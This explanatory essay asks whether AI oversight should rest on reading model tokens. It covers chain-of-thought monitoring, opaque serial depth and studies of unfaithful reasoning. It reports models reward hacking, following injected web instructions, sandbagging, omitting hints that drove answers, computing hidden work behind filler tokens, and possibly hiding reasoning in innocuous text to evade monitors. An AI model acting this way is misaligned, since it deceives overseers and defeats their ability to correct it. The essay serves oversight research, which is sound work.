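# Is the token output boundary a principled place to draw the line of oversight?

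## What the boundary is, and what would make it a principled line

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in between it computes with long lists of numbers called activations. The token output boundary is the point where the model turns activations into a token that people and other programs can read. The strongest current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and the companies that build them search this text for signs of deception, sabotage or cheating.

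Some researchers think oversight should rest on the token output boundary because text is the only part of the process anyone can inspect. Others think there is no sharp division between written and internal reasoning, so the line is a convenience and can move. The disagreement became urgent in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had designed its Astra model to do more computation before emitting each token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, described the alarm that followed among safety researchers.

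### One question, step by step

When a language model receives the question "What is the capital of the country where the Danube rises?", software splits it into about a dozen tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, each vector holds 2,560 numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of 34 layers, each of which adjusts every vector (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*).

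A layer works in two steps, which DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write as two additions to the vector x at position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that handles one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The vector at "rises" can therefore pick up something from "Danube", and some layers later it may hold something that amounts to "Germany", even though nobody has typed that word.

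After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One run from the first layer to these probabilities is called a forward pass. Separate code then samples, drawing one token at random according to the probabilities. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.8 and "The" has 0.1, the code draws "Berlin" 80% of the time. Under "greedy decoding", it always takes the likeliest token instead. The code appends the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S is the text so far, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means "append".

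If the sampled token is "Berlin", any step through Germany took place only in the activations. If it is "The", the model may continue "The Danube rises in Germany, so the answer is Berlin", and the step then appears in the text. Such text is called a chain of thought. Hashim compares it to writing down one's working in a hard maths problem, because a single pass can take a calculation only so far, a limit researchers call depth, and a written intermediate result gives the next pass a new place to start. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by rewarding good final answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts.

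### What the attention cache carries forward

In practice, the loop passes an attention cache (or "KV cache") from one step to the next along with the text. The cache stores the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, because recomputing every earlier position for each new token would be slow. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that the cache grows with the text. In Gemma 3-4B, it takes up about 136 kilobytes per token. When the model writes the word after "The", it reads from the cache what earlier layers computed at "Danube" and "rises", which may already include Germany.

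Levy and colleagues nonetheless argue that only the tokens carry state. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. They say the cache only saves time, because the model would rebuild exactly the same contents from the text. Qasim and colleagues tested this claim on six models of up to four billion parameters. When they removed the cache and recomputed everything, each model produced the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding as it had with the cache.

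A result from DeLise and Cromelin seems to point the other way. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, limited the cache to the latest 512 positions, and asked for the code after its own entry had dropped out. There were four candidate answers, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Mistral 7B picked the right code in 97 percent of trials and Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, in all of them, because entries still in the cache contained information about the code from when it was within reach. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was right in only 32 percent.

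The two findings are compatible. The cache adds nothing to the *whole* text, but it can hold much that is missing from the part still in view. Even when the whole text is available, a reader may see little of what can be recomputed from it, just as someone can read the axioms of geometry and know very few of the theorems that follow from them. The whiteboard comparison should therefore be corrected so that the forgetful person, on rereading each word, again has every thought that went with it the first time.

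A layer reads only what the layers beneath it have produced, at its own position or an earlier one, so cached information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. The top layer's output can reach the bottom layer only as a sampled token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading the text on this constraint.

### What an overseer can look at

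An overseer has three kinds of evidence. Actions and outputs are what the system does, such as the answers it gives, the commands it runs and the files it changes. Written reasoning is the chain of thought. Activations are the numbers the system computes internally, which an overseer can study only with instruments such as probes, small classifiers that each detect one property. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds messages between AI agents as a separate item. Messages in ordinary text count as outputs, but if agents exchanged vectors instead, those messages would belong with activations.

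Nobody can read all this evidence by hand, so developers use a monitor, usually a second AI model that flags what looks suspicious. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the monitor's performance from monitorability, which is whatever makes the watched system easier or harder to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) follows earlier work by Guan and colleagues in defining monitorability more sharply, as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The choice of property matters. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous capabilities, its wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and the overseer needs to predict why the model gave them, which may never be possible from outputs alone.

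Evaluators can measure monitorability by experiment. In one kind of test, they change something in a model's input, check whether its behaviour changes in response, and then see whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this kind of test to a Google text model. The score depends on the model, the monitor, the evidence and the property being monitored, so whether something is "inspectable" has no plain yes-or-no answer, even for text.

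The token output boundary runs between a model's activations and the tokens it produces. It is often confused with the line between the chain of thought and the answer that a user sees. Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, but can still read the full text in their own logs. A chain of thought hidden from users still consists of tokens, so it is on the readable side of the boundary.

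### The two positions

The case for basing oversight on tokens starts with how easy they are to inspect. Anyone who knows the language can read a transcript, and two readers who disagree can point to the same sentence. The text is also input to the next forward pass, so it is part of the process and not just commentary on it. Interpreting a vector of 2,560 numbers requires a trained instrument, and someone then has to establish that the instrument is right. People who take this position can accept that the text may be incomplete. They believe that whatever stays in activations is, for practical purposes, hidden, and that a developer who moves reasoning from text into activations gives up oversight in exchange for performance.

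The rival position starts from where the reasoning happens. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses: that multi-step reasoning runs mainly through internal states, that it runs mainly through the written text, and that the gains from "reasoning" come mostly from extra computation of any form. Wang judges the first the best default. On some tasks, replacing the written steps with meaningless filler preserves much of the benefit, which counts against the second hypothesis. Internal states can also indicate whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches it, which the third does not explain. On this account, the chain of thought is a partial interface to the internal reasoning, and how much of that reasoning it shows is a matter of degree. *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning* proposes a setting that would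 let developers adjust the amount.

Wang's evidence is weaker on oversight than on the science of reasoning. Wang acknowledges that most of the studies change text, internal states and amount of computation at once, and that text regains its importance in tasks that force the model to work through explicit steps. Somebody could also accept the whole argument and still want oversight to rest on text, reasoning that a partial view in plain English is better than a fuller one in numbers. The main question is whether the part of the reasoning that appears in the text includes what an overseer needs, and whether it will continue to do so.

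### Three questions for any system

A line can be useful without being principled. A speed limit is useful, but a council can change it, whereas the freezing point of water is principled because the water itself changes there. The token output boundary is useful if reading the text catches misbehaviour in today's models, for whatever reason. It is principled only if the reasons for drawing it there come from how such systems compute, and so still apply to the next design. Three questions distinguish a principled boundary from one that is only useful.

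In an ordinary transformer, a good candidate for a change in kind at the boundary is the reduction of the last layer's output vector to a single token. That vector never enters the cache, because the last layer makes its keys and values from its input. In Gemma 3-4B the vector occupies 5 kilobytes, or about 41,000 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries at most 18 bits. Quanta Magazine (2025) mentioned a possible loss of information as one reason some researchers want models to skip the conversion to tokens. Sampling also adds information, since the random draw determines which of several continuations the model will build on. However, the cache carries the results of all the lower layers past the boundary unchanged. Nor does the narrowness of the token channel guarantee that its contents are meaningful, since the same 18 bits could carry a private code instead of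 English.

Whether reasoning that matters for safety must cross the boundary depends on how many dependent steps a given harm requires and how many the model can take between one readable point and the next. The second number is known as opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wants companies to report it. A model can answer the Danube question without writing any reasoning, but planning to break into a computer network and hide the traces probably takes many more dependent steps than the model can complete in one pass. Models also write down reasoning when they don't need to, but an overseer who relies on this is relying on a habit that training can change. The limit on depth changes only if the design changes or the model learns to do more within each pass. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* therefore replaces the usual division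 into "necessary" and "not necessary" with a scale of levels.

Lastly, what crosses the boundary may not stay readable as developers train models harder and make them larger. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from all the earlier ones. The program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still report 42. Or it could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Either record would work for the program but mislead a reader. Levy and colleagues accept that training on huge amounts of human writing may make language models tend to use words in their ordinary sense, but they leave open how strong that tendency is.

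Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, UK AISI concluded that current oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in text. On this view, which is informed opinion about the future rather than measurement, the token output boundary is a useful line but has not yet been shown to be a principled one. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, could still rest on that line, but it would have to include repeated tests of whether the text remains readable and a plan for what the developer will do when a test fails.

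## A standard transformer that writes out its reasoning

The best case for drawing the line at tokens comes from the standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Its top layer can pass information back to its bottom layer only through a sampled token. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, infer that any sufficiently long chain of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text. If severe harm takes long reasoning and people can understand the text, an overseer who reads it has a good chance of spotting the harm before it happens.

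### Text as working memory

Suppose we give a model a list of 500 numbered cards, each naming another card, and ask where a player who starts at card 1 will be after 512 moves. The obvious method is to look up one card at a time. If each layer can do one lookup, a model with 62 layers can make 62 moves in a forward pass. The last layer may then hold "card 317", and the model has to write "317" so that the next pass can start from there.

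Korbak and colleagues define an "externalized reasoning property" with two parts: on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default, people can understand what it writes. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second depends on models' tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, which they learn from human writing.

A model may also write out reasoning that it could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Models that exploited flaws in their reward functions, or obeyed malicious instructions on a web page, have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers mostly grade a reasoning model's final answer and not its reasoning, so the reasoning can reveal an intention that the same training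 would punish in an answer. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of this openness came from necessity and how much from propensity, which training could remove. For example, a penalty on long reasoning might lead a model to stop writing out some steps.

Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, it may not need to write out the part an overseer cares about. A coding agent that plants a security hole in a large program has to write out much of the programming work, but the decision to plant the hole may take only a few steps, which could fit in one pass. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think sabotage likely does, as does a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers, because both take planning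 and the avoidance of detection. A simple bad action by a system that already has authority over something important is less likely to require it.

### What circuit theory adds

The card puzzle has a shortcut. In one round, a machine with many processors can work out where two moves lead from every card. In the next round, it can combine pairs of these results to find where four moves lead. Each round doubles the number of moves, so nine rounds cover 512. A network that completed one round per layer would need nine layers and no written reasoning. A task with many steps therefore requires a model to write out its reasoning only if the task has no such shortcut. Computational complexity theory studies which tasks have one.

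Its main tool here is the Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from start to finish. With one processor for each gate, depth is also the time the computation takes, because only steps that depend on one another have to run in sequence.

Earlier theorists showed that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Shallow circuits can solve these problems. Their depth stays the same as the input grows, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They may include "majority" gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a tighter limit for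 models that store each number in a fixed number of bits. These models can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

The same paper also proves that writing out T steps of chain of thought lets a transformer of constant depth solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each step can compute one gate and write down its value for later steps to use. Consistent with the theory, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy in experiments on composing permutations (tracking the result of many shuffles), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

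Mathematicians have proved only part of what the argument needs. They have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones. For deeper circuits, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) relies on the widely believed conjecture that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no low-depth circuits. Planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty, is thought to be one of these problems. If the conjecture is right, a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass.

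The conjecture was still open in late November 2026, after Anthropic released a proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, about circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to Boolean circuits. Nobody has even shown that #P, a class of counting problems at least as hard as any polynomial-time problem, lacks polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth around (log n)². A proof that some polynomial-time problem needs deeper circuits than that would also settle the question about #P, so it can hardly be easier to find.

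In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of another famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A faster method for 3-SAT reduces the total time needed to solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't settle the depth conjecture, which is about whether problems that already have fast algorithms can be divided among many processors. Still, researchers had derived many other results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its failure is a reason not to treat the depth conjecture as a theorem.

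These results also describe only how requirements grow as inputs get longer, so a developer can't use them to determine how much a particular model can do between one token and the next.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure of this. They use circuit depth rather than counting layers, which would be simplest, because people disagree about what a layer is. Normalisation, which rescales a vector, might count as its own layer or as part of a larger one. The circuit's gates handle real numbers at a fixed precision. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. Each gate adds one to the length of a path through the circuit.

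For a network that computes a function f with weights θ and has S parameters in total, the definition is:

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of size poly(S) of [ max over paths P in C of Length(P) ]

We compare all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function and choose the one whose longest path is shortest. The size limit excludes a giant table listing the right answer for every possible input, which would be shallow but exponentially large.

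To get from depth to *opaque* serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run of a model as one large circuit, in which each forward pass feeds its token to the later ones. They then mark certain points as interpretable. For each such point u, the function f^u computes the value at u from the nearest interpretable points before it, and:

Opaque serial depth = max over interpretable points u of Depth(f_θ^u)

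If every token in an ordinary transformer counts as interpretable, the longest unreadable stretch of computation is one forward pass, even if the model writes a hundred pages.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network is already nearly such a circuit. The main adjustment is to split sums into two-number additions, since a gate takes at most two inputs. Adding n numbers then requires a tree of additions with log₂ n levels, rounded up. For example, four numbers take two levels, because the two pairs can be added at the same time.

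Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero (depth 1). This gives 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1). This gives 4.
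- The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2). This gives 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

They did the same calculation by hand for the Gemma 3 family. In the 1B model, looking up the input token takes 19 levels. Of the 26 layers, 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and add 169 levels each. The other four attend to the whole text and add 151 + 2·log₂ T each, where T is the number of tokens. A final normalisation adds 17 levels and scoring the vocabulary adds 12, for a total of 4370 + 8·log₂ T. The table gives the results for all four models, along with those from a program the team released to automate the calculation.

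| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at full length | Automatic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The length of the text has little effect on the bound. Going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 raises it by only 140, or a little over 1 percent, for the 27B model. The automatic figures are about 28 percent higher than the manual ones because the program misses some simplifications, but the program runs in seconds, while a careful manual check takes hours.

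Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model had about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, and its bound was 4,096. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. But the test model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it at 512 tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design may account for only part of the difference.

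### How depth grows in other designs

The measure is most useful for comparing architectures. Let L be the number of layers, D the length of each activation vector, and T the number of tokens, T_cot of which are in the chain of thought. O(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | If the text or reasoning doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) | Rises slightly |
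| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | Nearly doubles, once T is much larger than L |
| Continuous latent thoughts | O(L·T_cot(log T + log D)) | Roughly doubles |
| Persistent black-box memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | Depends on how often the model reads and writes |

In a transformer, an unreadable path can go up through the layers and jump to a later position along the way, but it ends at the next token. A recurrent network updates a running state at every position, so each move to the next position is a separate step that builds on the previous state. With L layers and T positions, a path through a recurrent network can take at most L steps up and T steps across, for a total of L + T.

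Meta's Coconut model introduced continuous latent thoughts, which replace the written chain of thought with vectors. The model feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input, so paths can go down through the layers as well as up, and each thought adds the depth of a full forward pass. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 such steps, the bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

With black-box memory, a model stores activation vectors that it can retrieve in later conversations. It can read an item, work on it further and write it back, so any amount of hidden computation may have gone into an item. Counting the reads and writes would give a bound on that computation, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the bound to be too high to be reassuring.

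Some newer designs fall between these cases. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) places Mamba and DeltaNets there, although both normally run as recurrent networks. A mathematically equivalent calculation can process all positions in parallel while adding only modest depth. Since the definition concerns the function and not how a computer runs it, these models count as moderately deeper than transformers. A looped transformer, which runs its layers k times before it emits a token, has k times the depth of a single run. However, in one proposed variant, early loops at a new token can read cache entries that late loops wrote at previous tokens. Information can then pass from late loops back to early ones without going through the text, so depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

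The contrast between these designs depends on the conjecture about circuits. If every polynomial-time computation had a shallow circuit of moderate size, a thousand latent thoughts would have one too, and the exact definition would assign them a low depth even though the machine performed them one after another. Bounds calculated from a network's structure would not show this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see the general problem and suggest that experts might restrict the definition to "natural" or "reasonable" circuits for practical decisions.

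### The list of readable points

A more serious objection is that the result depends heavily on which points are listed as interpretable, and someone has to supply that list. If an interpretability team announced that it could fully read the vectors halfway up Gemma 3 27B, adding those vectors to the list would lower the bound by about half, although the model had not changed. If the written reasoning instead turned into a private code, its tokens would come off the list, and a chain of thought 1,000 tokens long would have about a thousand times the depth of one pass. Opaque serial depth therefore cannot show that the token output boundary is the right place for the line, because whoever does the calculation has already drawn it there by choosing which points to list as interpretable.

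It does support the conditional claim that if people can read the tokens, the unread reasoning between them has limited depth. The limit comes from how transformers compute, so it would hold even if nobody read the tokens. Whether people can read them is a separate, empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of interpretability, but they suggest two ways to judge whether a point belongs on the list.

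One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is enough for oversight is to see whether people can answer questions about how the model reasoned from the text alone. Evaluators choose a fact they already know about the computation, such as which method the model used to reach a correct answer, and ask a monitor to work it out from the text. A low score is hard to interpret, because the text may never have contained the information. Stress tests avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers must be in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models could do a task well only with a chain of thought, and researchers looked for prompts that would let them do it without alerting a monitor. The models struggled to do this, but the experiments tested only what prompts can achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to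 hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, since in theory a transformer can do so undetectably.

The other way is to ask what training optimised the point to do. If developers trained it to imitate human writing, or to produce text that people rate highly, its contents should mean roughly what they appear to mean. This becomes less certain as other incentives grow. On this basis, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank the chain of thought of a model without reasoning training as the most interpretable of six examples, and ordinary activations as the least. The chain of thought of a reasoning model comes third, because rewards for correct answers also shape it. They think these rewards still shape it much less than human text does, but that a large increase in such training could change this.

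Where the training history leaves doubt, they propose rewriting the reasoning in different words with the same meaning, feeding it back to the model, and checking whether the model does worse. If the model relied on a hidden pattern in the wording, the rewriting will probably destroy that pattern. A drop in performance is not conclusive, though, because unfamiliar phrasing alone can make a model do worse. The researcher who introduced this test therefore first gave the models a little extra training on both the original and the reworded text.

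Neither approach is defined in terms of tokens, so in principle a vector could pass both and a token could fail both. In today's ordinary transformers, written reasoning does reasonably well on both and raw activations do badly, which is a reason to draw the line at the text for these models.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a reader who understands a value will also learn how the model arrived at it. If a program's first draft reads "The answer is 8" and its second "The answer is 7", a reader can understand both drafts without knowing why the answer changed. A chain of thought usually explains more because models imitate the way people explain themselves in writing. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure that advantage. A text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage, can have the same depth as an ordinary transformer and still explain much less.

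### Redwood's rule for what counts

Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, replace this case-by-case judgement with a rule. They count a point as "natural-language-rooted" only if it meets these conditions:

- The model started from training on human-understandable material, and its outputs at that point began as imitations of that material. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
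- Developers have not added outputs whose meanings do not come from that training.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

They also state that training must not use backpropagation through the point, which they think the other conditions already imply. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network, works backward from an error to calculate how each earlier number should change. If it runs through a point, it can shape what appears there in tiny steps to suit the next layer, whether or not a person could understand the result. In ordinary models, drawing a token at random blocks this process. The token output boundary therefore has a distinctive role in training as well as in the flow of information, which is one of the better reasons to regard it as more than a convenience.

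The condition about kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could translate a model's final activations into a long passage of text, translate it back into activations, and feed those into the next pass. Every intermediate state would then consist of words. But if the passage were long enough to reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, the system would work just like one that passed vectors directly, and the words could come to mean anything. Sheffield and colleagues do not count such text as readable.

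Their rule and the Google DeepMind tests sometimes give opposite answers. In token superposition, the model passes on a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of drawing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the result interpretable, since it consists of familiar tokens and the model's training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's original training didn't include such blends. For a chain of 1,000 such steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would report the depth of a single pass, while Sheffield and colleagues would report a thousand times as much. The choice of readable points also makes a large difference for Google's DiffusionGemma.

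Redwood's rule is stricter about architecture but more lenient about training. If rewards for correct answers gradually turn a model's reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as rooted in natural language. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a company can calculate the number before it trains a model, while it can still choose another design. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but nobody could check that before training, and companies might respond by training the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less honest. As a result, their number can stay the same while the text becomes useless to an overseer.

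Sheffield and colleagues also get different figures from Google DeepMind because they allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so that one gate can replace several, and because they do more of the computation in parallel. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives a depth bound of 1,954, compared with 4,490 by the earlier method. A depth figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what each gate can compute. For models with secret designs, they recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

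On this measure, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would rise about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning could multiply depth by a thousand at once, a change large enough to stand out under either definition of a gate.

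### What the bound leaves open

All these numbers are upper bounds on what could happen between readable points. They are calculated from the architecture alone, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same depth as the trained one. Each level of depth is a single arithmetic operation, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 steps of thought. One layer of the 27B model has about 190 levels, many of which only help add up long lists of numbers.

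DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that a large amount of depth can come from harmless computation. Each of its 61 layers runs a normalisation routine twice, which adds about 100 levels each time, or about 12,200 in all. The routine works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their definition.

A model can also get better at hidden reasoning without getting deeper. Researchers have trained models to do in a single pass what used to take several written steps, which makes the text shorter and less informative. Redwood Research has therefore suggested that companies could also measure no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning.

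A low bound would be more useful to an overseer than a high one, because it would rule out long hidden plans, while a high bound shows only that there is room for them. But we can't call a bound low without knowing how much depth a dangerous plan requires. Neither group estimates this, and the theory of circuits doesn't provide an estimate for a network of fixed size.

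## Reasoning models whose text omits what drove the answer

Limited depth forces a model to write out long calculations, but it doesn't force the model to write down everything that influenced its answer. A model can take a shortcut that needs only a step or two, then write several paragraphs that never mention it. An overseer could read every token of those paragraphs without learning what they would most want to know, which is what drove the answer.

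### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known experiment on this appears in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, but researchers still use its design, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another looked like leaked grading code that accepted only that option. If a model chose B without a hint and C with a hint for C, the hint had probably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

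Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7 percent of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9 percent of the time, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers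 would miss most of the acknowledgements.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers classify the answers. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, but the 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss as an effect of the classification method.

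Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and any readable account must omit most of them. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated how often at least one in a group would mention the hint. For Gemma 3-4B and the professor hint, it was nearly 90 percent with groups of 16.

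This gives an overseer little reassurance, because an overseer normally sees only one chain of thought per action. If each chain had an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 89 percent of the time. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, sampling more chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning, by changing which arguments the model writes. A reader can then see the arguments but not why the model wrote them.

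### Dots that help a model compute

A model can even benefit from text with no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model has to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10, which counts as zero. On long lists, the model did badly when it had to answer immediately, but it got every answer right when a row of dots came first.

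The dots help because the layers run at every position, whatever token is there. At each dot, the model can add one pair of numbers and check whether a third completes the sum. It stores the results in the attention cache, where the final position collects them, and they never appear in the text.

The pairs are independent, so the model can process them in parallel. Pfau and colleagues point out that dots, unlike written intermediate results, cannot take a transformer beyond the shallow-circuit class TC⁰ unless their number grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length. Filler therefore doesn't undermine the serial-depth argument, but a model can do a great deal of parallel work while producing filler without showing any of that work in the text.

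In 2024, models needed specially designed training to use filler, and commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it. Larger models now benefit without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 could write its own filler when asked. Counting to 25 before answering raised its accuracy on the same task from 28.7 to 45.8 percent. The benefit varies a lot by task. When asked to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21 to 24 percent.

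Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models used what they had computed at the dots by replacing the cache entries at those positions with those from another problem. In the equations task, this changed the answer about 35 percent of the time and made the other problem's answer much more likely. They also recovered intermediate values from the activations in 82 to 94 percent of examples. A reader could therefore learn a lot from the activations but nothing from the tokens, the reverse of what the token output boundary would lead us to expect. The tasks were unusually easy to decode, since each had a few definite intermediate values.

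Pfau and colleagues note that the benefit of a long row of dots comes from spare capacity in the activations, not from the dots, so any text that takes little effort to produce could have the same effect. An overseer who is suspicious only of dots might miss such text.

### Computing and rationalising

Emmons and colleagues distinguish between reasoning text that is part of the computation and text that justifies an answer the model has already reached. If a model writes down 408 as an intermediate step in a long multiplication, changing that number would change the answer. But a paragraph on the merits of option C may not affect the answer if the model chose C because a professor recommended it. A reader cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds of text, because a good argument looks the same whether or not the model used it.

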